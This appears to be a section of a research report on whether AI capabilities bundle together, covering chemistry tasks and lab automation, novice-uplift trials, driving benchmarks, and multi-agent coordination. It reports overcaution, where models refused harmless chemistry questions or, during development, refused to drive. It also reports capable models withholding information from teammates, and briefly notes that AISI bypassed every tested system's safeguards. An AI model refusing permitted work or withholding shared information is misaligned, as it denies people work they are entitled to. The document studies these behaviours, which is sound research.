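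The strongest models did only modestly better than chance. A simple statistical model that the researchers trained on the company's data beat every language model on seven of the eight reaction types, and Claude Opus 5 did best on the eighth. In a separate test, the models chose the better catalyst in 95 pairs of otherwise identical reactions, and none did significantly better than chance. With so few pairs, a model would need to get about 60% right to be clearly distinguishable from guessing, so the test could have missed a small amount of skill.

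Longer reasoning generally raised scores on the basic questions but did not significantly improve predictions of reaction outcomes, and for many models it seemed to make those predictions worse. A model can count rings by working carefully through a structure, but Wang and colleagues argue that reasoning alone generally can't establish whether a reaction will work, and that the models lack the necessary knowledge and intuition. Most models outside the Claude family were also too optimistic about whether reactions would work. This may be because chemists publish successful reactions more often than failed ones, which would leave models with few failures to learn from.

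The comparison favours the statistical model, which had learned from the same laboratory's results. The language models had not seen those results, and they could not run an experiment and adjust. Boiko and colleagues had tested that kind of adjustment in 2023. GPT-4 chose conditions for a reaction, learned the yield from a table of published results, and chose again, up to 20 times. The researchers scored each choice as

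(yield − average yield) / (best yield − average yield)

A score of 0 means doing no better than random choice, and 1 is the best possible score. If the average yield is 40% and the best is 90%, conditions that yield 65% score 0.5. GPT-4's scores rose as it received more results, and on one set of reactions it did better than a standard optimisation method. The researchers didn't know whether GPT-4 had seen the published results in training, but its first guesses were sometimes poor, which suggests that it wasn't simply recalling them. A model that predicts badly may therefore still be useful to a chemist who can run many cheap experiments.

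### Running laboratory instruments

The optimisation test used Coscientist, an early demonstration of a language model running laboratory equipment. GPT-4 acted as the planner, with commands to search the web, run Python code, look up documentation, and carry out an experiment.

In the main demonstration, Coscientist had to perform two standard reactions that join carbon atoms. It looked up the reactions, chose suitable ingredients from those on a plate, calculated the volumes and wrote code for a robot that dispenses small amounts of liquid. The code used a wrong command for the robot's heating and shaking module, which came out after GPT-4's training data ended. Coscientist consulted the documentation, corrected the code and ran it successfully. Chemical analysis found the intended products of both reactions. People moved the plates by hand but made none of the decisions.

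Most of this work was programming and reading manuals. Models have improved greatly at programming since 2023, so running instruments is probably the part of chemistry that benefits most directly from general progress. But good code does not prevent physical faults. When Coscientist ordered an analysis of caffeine at a remote laboratory, the instrument injected an air bubble along with the sample. Boiko and colleagues concluded that such laboratories need automated quality control.

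Later systems have gone further. Stanford HAI describes ChemAgents, a 2025 system in which Llama-3.1-70B controlled a robotic platform that made compounds and optimised reactions. By then, Llama-3.1-70B was well behind the best available models, which suggests the scaffold and robot contributed much of the ability. onepot AI, where Coscientist's lead author now works, uses language models for coding, data analysis and synthesis planning alongside its automated laboratory, but its benchmark does not yet test models that operate a lab themselves.

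*Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models*, a 2026 review, concludes that most work with language models in catalysis is still proof of concept, with constrained tasks, carefully chosen tools and substantial human oversight. Single demonstrations show that a language model can run laboratory equipment, but not how often it would succeed in an unfamiliar laboratory. Repeated runs, such as those on AISI's cyber ranges, give better evidence of reliability.

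### Helping a person at the bench

A model can help someone in the lab by writing a protocol (step-by-step instructions) or by working out what went wrong. AISI found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds (interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. This is a ratio of odds, not of success rates, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 54% would have succeeded with AI.

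AISI also tests models on questions about experiments that have gone wrong. A model first beat human experts on these questions in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model AISI tested could. But these tests score only the models' advice, and a novice would still have to follow it correctly.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial to test whether help from language models leads to success in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked independently on five biology tasks over eight weeks, with a goal for each task but no protocol.

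The primary measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

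The trial was imprecise because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

They then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that the effect was positive. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. These results suggest a modest benefit, although a small negative effect remains possible.

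Several things may have limited the benefit. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and novices may not have recognised the errors. A model's stated confidence may not help them do so. On ChemBench's questions about chemical safety, GPT-4 rated its confidence at 1 out of 5 for the one answer it got right and at an average of 4 for the six it got wrong. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual technique is easier to show than to describe.

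It is unclear whether using a model more would have helped. In AISI's internal studies, novices who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed, but Hong and colleagues found no clear relationship in cell culture, the only task where they checked for one. Neither finding establishes cause, since motivated people may both ask more questions and work harder, while people who are struggling may also ask more.

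The trial puts only a loose limit on how much AI could help someone do chemistry. The upper bound of 2.62 applies to tasks like the five in the trial, and a chemical synthesis may not be similar enough. Growing cells requires sterile technique over many days, whereas a synthesis may depend on controlling temperature and separating the product from by-products, so a model could be much more helpful with one than with the other. The participants also had only four hours of training and used models from mid-2025, so more practised users or newer models might do better. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the materials and a fully equipped laboratory, which a novice working alone would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk.

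### Assessing hazardous uses

Developers and governments also use expert comparisons, troubleshooting tests and uplift trials like this one to help judge whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. Developers compare the evidence with thresholds for stronger precautions. Anthropic has two in this area, CB-1 for help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones.

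Both thresholds combine chemistry and biology, so a model could reach either through its biology capabilities alone. We therefore could not infer how well a model does chemistry from the fact that it has reached CB-1.

AISI also reports on chemistry and biology together, but it gives separate expert baselines. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 48% on its chemistry questions and 38% on its biology questions. AISI's headline finding, that models exceed experts by up to 60%, comes from biology and implies a score of about 61%. AISI described chemistry as "quickly catching up". Part of the gap between the subjects comes from the baselines, because a model that scored 61% on both sets would beat the biology experts by 60% but the chemistry experts by only 27%.

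The same problem affects AISI's finding that models are almost 90% better than experts at troubleshooting. Alongside that figure, AISI gives an expert score of 44%, which is the biology baseline. The chemistry baseline was 38%. The protocol-writing results also come from biology. Evidence under the heading "chemistry and biology" is therefore often much stronger for biology.

### Capability tests and safeguard tests

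Capability tests measure what a model can do, ideally with its safeguards off, while safeguard tests measure whether it refuses harmful requests and how much effort it takes to get around the refusal. Hong and colleagues gave participants models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so those filters can't explain the small benefit.

In one of Wang and colleagues' capability tests, Claude Fable 5 refused 75 of the 800 basic molecule questions at high reasoning effort, which distorted its score. Its average was 87.5% when refusals counted as wrong and 96.4% when Opus 5 answered the questions Fable refused. The lower figure probably understates what Fable's weights can do, and the higher one is the combined result of two models.

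Wang and colleagues also tested refusals directly, using synthesis requests for compounds that ranged from harmless to banned. One model refused almost everything, including about 95% of the harmless requests in one format, and another complied with nearly everything, but neither result measures skill in chemistry.

A more capable model doesn't necessarily have stronger safeguards. AISI compared models' scores on graduate-level science questions with their resistance to a set of attacks, and the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested, but one system took 10 minutes of expert time and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which is among the best-defended areas, so they don't show how well the same safeguards would work for chemistry.

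Removing a hazardous ability, rather than having the model refuse to use it, would require changing the model itself, for example by filtering hazardous material out of the training data.

### How far chemistry comes as a package

The evidence is strongest for answering questions, where the best models have matched or beaten trained chemists on broad written tests. There is also evidence that models can run instruments, but mainly for constrained jobs with prepared equipment and software. Models can plan syntheses of well-documented compounds, but they predict the outcomes of unpublished reactions poorly. The evidence that models help people with bench work is weakest, because the best trial found at most a modest benefit and tested biology rather than chemistry.

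These abilities can still be correlated across models. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Claude models scored highest on the basic molecule questions and were also the best language models on seven of the eight reaction types. However, they answered the molecule questions almost perfectly and predicted reactions only slightly better than chance.

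## Driving: general models, adapted models and specialists

A driver has to use a view of the road to set steering and speed before that view goes out of date. Three kinds of system can do this, and people who claim that "AI can drive" often mix them up. An unmodified general-purpose model receives camera images and a way to control the car, but no extra training. An adapted model is a general-purpose model that developers have trained further on driving data. A specialist system, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving, is built only to drive.

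Good driving is direct evidence that capabilities coexist only when the general model doing it is unmodified. When an adapted model drives well, this shows that general training was a useful starting point, but the extra training changes the model's weights and may remove some of its original abilities. A specialist's success shows that machines can drive, but it doesn't show that a system that can drive has other capabilities too.

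A system's label doesn't always show which kind it is. *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an adapted model, which Waymo built on Google's Gemini, as a "generalist" because it does several driving tasks, such as planning a path and detecting objects. In other systems the language model does very little of the driving. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) gives the example of Talk2Drive, which turns a passenger's spoken requests into settings for existing driving software.

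### Four ways to measure driving

In the simplest tests, a model answers questions about pictures of a road, such as which way a nearby car is moving. A model can do well on these tests without ever controlling a vehicle.

In an open-loop test, the model receives recorded images and the car's recent motion, then plans a path for the next few seconds, but the plan never controls the car. The score is usually the average distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took.

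In a closed-loop test, the model's actions change what it sees next. Most of these tests use simulators. *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes one of them, CARLA Leaderboard 2.0. Its routes are about 10 km long, with more than 20 types of hazard, and it records how much of each route a system completes and how many infractions it commits. NAVSIM is a compromise between open-loop and closed-loop testing. It simulates the car following its planned path, but other road users don't react to the car.

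Developers and regulators can count crashes or human interventions on real roads. These counts depend on where people use the system and how readily a supervisor takes over. This is true of the Tesla data that METR used for its driving trend.

### What a good open-loop score can hide

Suppose a system's plans drift 10 cm to the left every second. In an open-loop test, each new plan starts from the position the human driver reached, so the error one second ahead is always 10 cm, which looks excellent. On a road, the errors would add up. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 85 cm to spare on each side, so it would cross the line in about nine seconds. A good driver would notice the drift and steer back, but an open-loop test doesn't measure whether the system can do this.

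Averages can also hide rare disasters. If a system plans to stop two metres too late in one scene out of 1,000, its average error rises by only 2 mm, even if a pedestrian is standing in those two metres. The score can also penalise good driving. A system that passes an obstacle on the right gets a large error if the human driver passed on the left, although both paths may be safe.

A system can achieve a low error on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives, without any images of the road. Ego-MLP, a small network that receives only the car's recent motion, has an average error of 0.35 metres on plans up to three seconds ahead. EMMA, which has cameras all round the car and Gemini's general training, has an error of 0.32 metres. This small advantage is weak evidence of driving skill because, as Hwang and colleagues acknowledge, a system can solve many nuScenes scenes just by extending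 the car's past path.

### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

Suppose a car has the same small chance, *p*, of a failure in each mile. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*pn*). This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So if a car has driven *n* miles without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate per mile is about 3/*n*.

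Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied this to road deaths in 2016. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a system's rate is lower, it would have to drive

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars that drove day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

Even a safe system would probably fail this test. One as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and have only a 5% chance of none. A system with half the human death rate would have a 22% chance. Developers also keep updating their software, and miles driven by an old version are only indirect evidence about a new one.

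It takes fewer miles to compare a system with human drivers on less serious events, because they happen more often. If people had a certain kind of crash once every 500,000 miles, 1.5 million miles without one would be enough to show that a system had a lower rate. But that wouldn't establish how often the system causes a death.

This standard is very different from the 50% success rate that testers often use for software tasks. A car with a 50% chance of finishing a one-mile trip without a failure would fail every 1.4 miles on average. A car that matched the human death rate would have a 50% chance of driving 64 million miles without a death, or about 240 years of non-stop driving at 30 mph. The comparison is inexact because most driving failures kill nobody.

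### Do models use the picture?

A model that answers questions about a road scene may be relying on the wording of the question. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* with DriveBench, a set of about 20,000 questions. They tested 12 vision-language models (language models that also accept images), including two adapted to driving, then replaced the images with black ones and asked the questions again.

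On multiple-choice questions about how nearby objects were moving, GPT-4o scored 59.0% with the images and 59.5% without them. Random guessing among the three options would score about 33%, and people who saw the images scored 93.3%. The questions often named the camera and the object's position in the picture, which made some answers easy to guess. Other models relied more on the images. Qwen2-VL-72B, for example, scored 60.0% with them and 23.5% without.

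GPT-4o also did almost as well without images on open-ended questions about what the car should do. It scored 75.8 out of 100 with images and 73.2 without, as graded by another language model. General advice such as keeping a safe distance is reasonable in most scenes, so a model can give a plausible answer without seeing the images.

Unbalanced data can make the scores even more misleading. In the dataset that Xie and colleagues drew on, "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of the questions about the car's own next move. After they balanced the answers, GPT-4o scored 25.5%, about the same as guessing among four options, while people scored 69.5%.

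These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, clearly used the images in the ChemExplain chemistry test. But the results still show why a good score on road questions doesn't establish that a model can see what matters for driving.

### General models adapted to driving

EMMA, from 2024, is an early example of an adapted model. Waymo fine-tuned one of the smallest Gemini models to write a car's future positions as text. The model received camera images, the car's recent path and an instruction such as "turn left".

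To find out whether Gemini's general training helped, Hwang and colleagues also trained the same design on nuScenes from random weights. This version's average error was 0.37 metres, compared with 0.32 for the one that started from Gemini. A claim of transfer needs this kind of controlled comparison, and the result suggests that learning from general text and images helps a model plan a path. However, the test was open-loop, and a network without cameras has an average error of 0.35 metres on it.

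Driving data mattered at least as much. General training alone didn't put EMMA ahead of Wayformer, a specialist model. On Waymo's internal planning test, EMMA's error five seconds ahead was 0.68 metres and Wayformer's was 0.63. Training on about 200,000 hours of Waymo's driving data reduced EMMA's error to 0.61 metres, and EMMA was still improving when it had used the whole dataset. Writing out its reasoning before planning reduced the error further, to 0.54 metres.

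The researchers also trained EMMA on planning, object detection and lane mapping together. This made detection 5.5% better than training on detection alone, but planning only 1.4% better, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. It is therefore unclear whether training on the three tasks together improved planning, even though they are closely related.

The published tests of EMMA concern driving, so they don't show whether it kept Gemini's other abilities. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), by the Qwen Team and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, examines this question in a driving version of Qwen3.5-4B, a small general-purpose model. The researchers made 26% of the training examples general images and text to limit catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. They report that the adapted model became much better at driving questions and largely kept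 its general abilities.

The same project tested how much of the necessary knowledge the original model already had. The researchers first left its weights unchanged and trained only an added module to locate objects and map the space around the car in three dimensions. This worked poorly, so they trained the model's weights too. The original weights may have contained some knowledge of three-dimensional layout, but not in a form the module could easily use.

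Another added network, with about 1.1 billion parameters, produces the path from the general model's internal state. The researchers trained this planner while keeping the general model fixed. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* can therefore hold a conversation and plan a drive, but the language model's weights alone can't do both. The complete system scored 90.7 on NAVSIM, while the researchers describe its results in AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator, only as promising.

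NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) also trains a model to explain its driving decisions. The model's reasoning traces identify what in the scene led to a manoeuvre and why. The project's credits include large-scale fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, human labelling and tests in a vehicle, so the model's driving ability is evidence about adapted models, not unmodified ones.

Carmakers have a financial reason to combine these abilities. According to the Qwen-Drive paper, production cars are moving towards one computer for both driving and cockpit functions, such as a voice assistant. A single model that handles both would save computing power. If such models become common, that will partly reflect deliberate spending on each skill, as the contingent explanation of bundling predicts.

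### Unmodified models at the wheel

Most earlier driving tests of language models used either questions about recorded scenes or simulations with small or adapted models. In September 2026, Ramabadran and colleagues published what they believe is the first benchmark in which general-purpose models must drive a real car.

The researchers connected four models to a 2022 Toyota Corolla in a parking lot. A model could request camera images, set the steering, speed and duration of a movement, or stop the car. Driver-assistance software called openpilot carried out the commands but did not choose the path. Cones marked a 127-metre course with one left turn, two right turns and some gentle bends. Models could request speeds of up to 3.5 metres per second (about 8 mph), and a safety driver kept a foot over the brake.

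Each model had up to three attempts within one conversation and wrote a reflection after each failure. The table gives the share of the course each model completed and the median time between an action and the next movement command.

| Model | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt | Time to next command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 100% | Not needed | 4.9 seconds |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9% | 10% | 45% | 22.2 seconds |
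| Grok 4.6 | 8% | 11% | 10% | 12.5 seconds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 6% | 5.4 seconds |

Astra reached the finish area 4 minutes and 44 seconds after its first command, whereas a person would need less than a minute. One success in two attempts is compatible with almost any success rate between 1% and 99%, and the attempts weren't independent because Astra could learn from the first. The 49% score on the first attempt depends on the scoring rule, which counts progress made within four metres of the centre of the route. A three-metre limit would have reduced the score to 17%.

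The models used different scaffolds, so the fairest comparison is between Astra and Sol, which both used OpenAI's Codex. They also took about the same time to issue commands, so response time probably doesn't explain why Astra finished and Sol never got past the first corner.

Eight of the eleven attempts ended at that corner. The models could see the cones but misjudged which side of a diagonal line the lane was on. Sol took the cones' colours to mark the left and right edges. After two failures, it wrote that it would ignore the colours, but it then drove straight on and failed in the same place. It therefore had trouble changing how it drove as well as finding its mistake. Fable's third attempt went better, mainly because it read the first line of cones correctly.

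The controls affected how much driving ability the models could show. Earlier versions asked them to describe a path in metres or specify its curvature, but they judged distances and curvature poorly from images. In the final version, they set the steering as a percentage and could compare it with the car's measured steering. The researchers did not compare these designs in controlled tests, so a better interface might raise the scores further. The researchers' instructions also implied that a 90-degree turn at one metre per second would take about 60 seconds, when the car needed only about 25. During development, Astra often refused to drive, which had to be resolved before the test could measure its ability.

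Ramabadran and colleagues think the models probably had little or no training specifically on driving, and see the result as impressive generalisation. That is plausible, but they could not inspect the training data, and the models may have learned from driving videos, simulators or games. Astra's success therefore doesn't show that its driving ability came only from training on other skills.

### Latency, on-board computing and physical control

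In driving, unlike in most domains, taking longer to think makes the task harder because the car keeps moving. At 30 mph, a car would travel about 66 metres in the 4.9 seconds that Astra typically took to issue a command. Even at low speeds in the parking lot, the car moved about four metres between the last image Astra received and the moment its next command took effect.

Fable often let the car stop while it reasoned. This kept it from driving on an outdated image but slowed the steering. The wheel took about 4.0 seconds to complete most of a steering change when the car was stationary, and 1.9 seconds when it was already moving.

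Adapted models are faster, but they face a trade-off between speed and reasoning. Waymo's researchers built a version of EMMA that processes three frames a second, or one every 4.5 metres at 30 mph. To reach that frame rate, they removed the written reasoning, among other changes. Written reasoning had improved EMMA's planning by 6.7% in an earlier experiment. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) proposes running slow reasoning and fast control separately, at five and 20 times a second. A car at 30 mph would then move about 2.7 metres between rounds of reasoning and 0.7 metres between control updates.

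The largest general-purpose models run in data centres, and the Corolla's test laptop used a phone's mobile connection. A car in traffic can't depend on a connection that might drop, so it needs a model small enough to run on its own computer, which is one reason the adapted models above are small. A large model might be good at both chemistry and driving but still be too slow or too big to control a car safely. A model in a data centre could therefore have both capabilities before any model that runs in a car does.

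Driving requires less physical control than many robot tasks. A model needs to choose only steering and speed, and existing controllers can handle the motors and brakes. A household robot may also have to grasp objects of different shapes and control how hard it pushes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. This suggests that physical work remains hard for machines, but we can't tell from the figure alone whether the robots failed to understand the tasks or to carry out the movements.

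Unmodified vision-language models have also controlled real robots, but in the experiments that Ramabadran and colleagues describe, the robot waited while the model chose each action. Delays therefore mattered less than they would in a car. General-purpose agents in simulated environments were better at high-level tasks than at low-level control, and Bengio and colleagues list reasoning about physical space among the weaknesses of general-purpose systems. These findings are consistent with the errors at the first corner, where the models had trouble locating the lane and steering through the turn.

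### Is driving an exception to bundling?

If driving were a real exception, we would expect it to stay poor as general models improved. The parking-lot results weakly suggest otherwise, since Astra did much better than Sol, as it had on the Zero Energy cyber range. But one trial each of four models can't establish a correlation. Sol's failures also show that a model can do well on isolated cyber tests and have almost no driving ability.

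Whether a general-purpose model can drive as well as do other things depends on how good its driving has to be. Astra has shown that such a model can steer through an empty parking lot once, under supervision and below walking pace. There appears to be no published test of an unmodified frontier model driving in traffic, so there is no evidence that any such model meets the standard for public roads. General models have mostly driven badly so far, but they have been tested too little to establish that driving is an exception to the bundling of capabilities.

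The adapted models suggest why progress might remain uneven. Gemini's general training gave EMMA a better start, but EMMA outperformed the specialist only after training on a very large driving dataset. The contingent explanation of bundling would be favoured if unmodified models need similar data to drive well. Good driving on unfamiliar courses without such data would favour the deep explanation.

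## Coordination among several AI agents

Unlike driving a car or attacking a network, coordination requires at least two agents. It is what a group achieves beyond what its members would achieve separately.

Agents coordinate when they adjust their work to one another's and the result is better than their separate work put together. For example, three agents translating a long contract coordinate when one finds a definition in clause 40 and the other two change their wording to fit it. If each only translates a third of the contract, they have divided the labour, and if they also send one another progress reports, they have communicated. If each translates the whole contract and someone picks the best version, they have duplicated effort.

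Duplicated effort can raise a group's score a lot, so it is easy to mistake for coordination. If an agent has a 30% chance of solving a problem, three independent copies have a 66% chance of at least one success, just as repeated attempts raise a single agent's chances on a cyber test. A tester who can recognise the right answer gets this improvement even if the agents never communicate.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes communication (passing messages) from coordination (directing what the agents do). *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines coordination as an agent's capability to act and communicate in accordance with others. The question of bundling concerns this individual capability, but many tests measure only how well the whole group does.

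### Giving a team and a single agent the same budget

A team of four agents usually uses more computation than one agent, so a higher score may come only from the extra computation. Comparing the team with a single agent that has the same total token budget controls for this.

In an invented example, one agent with 1 million tokens solves 40% of a set of problems, and each doubling of its budget adds 10 percentage points. A team of four agents, with 1 million tokens each, solves 55%, which is 15 points more but uses four times as many tokens. With two doublings, to 4 million tokens, the single agent solves 60%, so at equal budgets the team is 5 points worse.

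When a group of agents is compared with a single agent on an equal token budget, the count has to include the tokens agents read as well as those they write. A 1,000-token message to three teammates adds 1,000 written tokens and 3,000 read tokens. The comparison also leaves out speed. Four agents working at once may finish much sooner than one, which could justify using more tokens.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared the two at equal budgets of thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on intermediate reasoning. On questions that require several linked facts, single agents consistently matched or beat teams. The paper explains this with a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. If one agent reads the facts and a second sees only the first agent's message, then

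*I*(answer; message) ≤ *I*(answer; facts)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The message can lose information about the answer but can't add any.

The inequality limits what an ideal reader could learn, but a real model that handles long documents poorly might do better with a good summary from another agent than with the full text. The argument also assumes that one agent could have had all the facts, which is not true if some are private or there are too many for one model to read.

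### Games, unfamiliar partners and networks

Games were an early test of coordination. In 2022, Meta introduced Cicero, a system that plays the board game Diplomacy. Seven players negotiate privately and then move at the same time. A planning program predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's own, while a language model wrote messages to fit the plan. In an online league, Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players who had taken part in more than one game. It was built only for Diplomacy, so its performance is not evidence that capabilities bundle together.

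*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) tested agents in a game of shared kitchen work with varied partners. Specialist agents that had learned by trial and error did better than agents based on language models in most settings. Predicting a partner's next job was not enough for good coordination. Two of the language-model agents made these predictions about equally well, but one acted on them more consistently and duplicated less work.

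Copies of one model can also succeed through shared habits. Suppose a model picks the first of three options 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. Two copies will choose the same option 66% of the time, compared with 33% for agents that choose at random. If a game rewards them for choosing different options, the same habit cuts their success rate from 67% to 34%.

The results of *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) are consistent with this. Copies of the same model played games without exchanging messages, knowing the other players were also copies. In most types of two-player game, they beat the score expected at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. But open-weight models scored below that level in games where the players had to choose differently, as did most models in team games with three options.

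Testers can check for shared habits by comparing self-play, in which an agent works with copies of itself, with cross-play, in which it works with different agents. Agents that do well only in self-play may be relying on conventions that other agents don't share. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) measures failure rates in both settings for agents based on models from five developers, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

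In a network test, the agents have to reach a consistent answer while each communicates only with its neighbours. *AgentsNet* (2025) draws on research into distributed computing, where a classic problem is to give every member of a network a different colour from its neighbours. Two red neighbours may both notice the clash and switch to blue, so that they clash again. They need a rule for who moves first, but no agent can see the whole network to impose one.

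### Two programmers on one codebase

CooperBench, by Khatua and colleagues, tests coordination on 652 tasks based on 12 real software libraries. Each task has two features that are compatible but usually affect overlapping code. Two copies of a model build one feature each in separate workspaces. They can send each other messages but can't see each other's code. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes, and the pair succeeds only if both features pass their tests. For comparison, a single agent builds both features.

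| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 55% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 39% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 62% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 73% |

Every model did worse in a pair than alone. The comparison kept the workload equal but not the number of tokens. Still, a limited budget is unlikely to explain the drop, because each agent could take up to 100 actions and raising that limit did not help. The separate workspaces are a bigger handicap. Human programmers can usually look at each other's code, but these agents had to rely on what their partner told them.

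Larger teams did even worse. On 46 of the easier tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. If each added agent brought another feature that had to work, some of this decline would happen even without coordination problems. For example, if each agent succeeded independently 83% of the time, two would both succeed 69% of the time, three would all succeed 57% of the time, and four 47%. The measured decline is steeper, although 46 tasks are too few to say by how much.

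GPT-5 pairs succeeded about 28% of the time whether or not they could send messages. With messages, more of their changes merged without a conflict (20% instead of 14%), because the agents agreed on who would edit which lines. But in one case, two agents divided up the lines and still failed because they hadn't discussed what values their code should use. *AgentWorld* (2026), a benchmark of long cooperative tasks, likewise found that, of its four main models, GPT-5 Mini sent the most messages but came third in success.

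Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs to identify the causes. In 42%, an agent did not take account of its partner's work, even though the partner had described it clearly. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in the remaining 26%, agents failed to share information or answer questions. Most of these failures happened after the agents had exchanged the information they needed.

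### When teams help

Whether a team helps depends heavily on the task. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an independent team, agents work separately and a program joins their answers. In a centralised team, one agent assigns and checks the work. In a decentralised team, the agents debate until they agree, and a hybrid team has both a leader and direct discussion.

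| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | About 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | About 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | About 56% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line work | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Teams did best at financial analysis, where one agent could read news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. They did worst at planning in Minecraft, a game in which players craft objects from materials. A single agent could make a wall in three steps: looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. A team might assign one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and then use much of its budget passing messages.

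Even in financial analysis, most of the improvement came without coordination. The independent team, whose members never communicated, scored about 55%, achieving about 20 of the 28 percentage points that the best team gained over a single agent. Agents directing or responding to one another can account for at most the other 8 points.

The budgets may also have been less equal than they seem. Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same maximum number of reasoning steps, but they also report that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance. If the teams used more tokens in these tests, the extra computation may explain part of their success in finance, and it makes their failure at planning more striking.

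Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less left to gain and the coordination overhead remains. There are clear exceptions. A decentralised team slightly improved on a single agent's 63% success rate at office tasks, while most teams did no better than a single agent at command-line work, even though the single agent succeeded only 34% of the time. The researchers' statistical model correctly identified the best arrangement for 87% of held-out cases, but it explained only about 37% of the variation in scores. A much simpler version, based on general capability and the numbers of tools and agents, explained 36%.

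### Do stronger models coordinate better?

In CooperBench, the models that coded best alone did not keep the largest share of their performance when working in pairs. MiniMax-M2 kept 39% of its solo success rate, while the much weaker Qwen3-30B kept 73%, although Qwen3-30B's solo rate was already low. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) also found that models that do well alone can do worse when they must collaborate.

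*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* reports a larger reversal. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%, although both were told to maximise the group's revenue. The researchers automated one side of the communication to distinguish agents that used information badly from agents that didn't share it. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it, and small rewards for sharing improved their results. A low score like o3's may therefore partly reflect how the model tends to behave rather than what it can do.

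The newest and broadest evidence suggests that coordination roughly follows general capability. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 240 tasks covering eight aspects of teamwork, such as getting information from colleagues and noticing work that nobody owns. Each model first did a task alone with all the facts, then in a team where nothing went wrong, and then with a scripted teammate that caused a problem. The researchers scored a model only on tasks it had solved alone, so that a lack of technical skill would not count as bad teamwork.

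Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.6 out of 100, GPT-6 Astra 76.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 71.0, while the weakest model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 19.1. Across the 17 models with a score on Artificial Analysis's general capability index, teamwork scores correlated with the index at 0.92. A single component explained 71% of the variance in the eight teamwork scores, much like the general factor in other benchmarks. These results seem to weaken the earlier hint from τ²-Bench that working with others follows general scores less closely.

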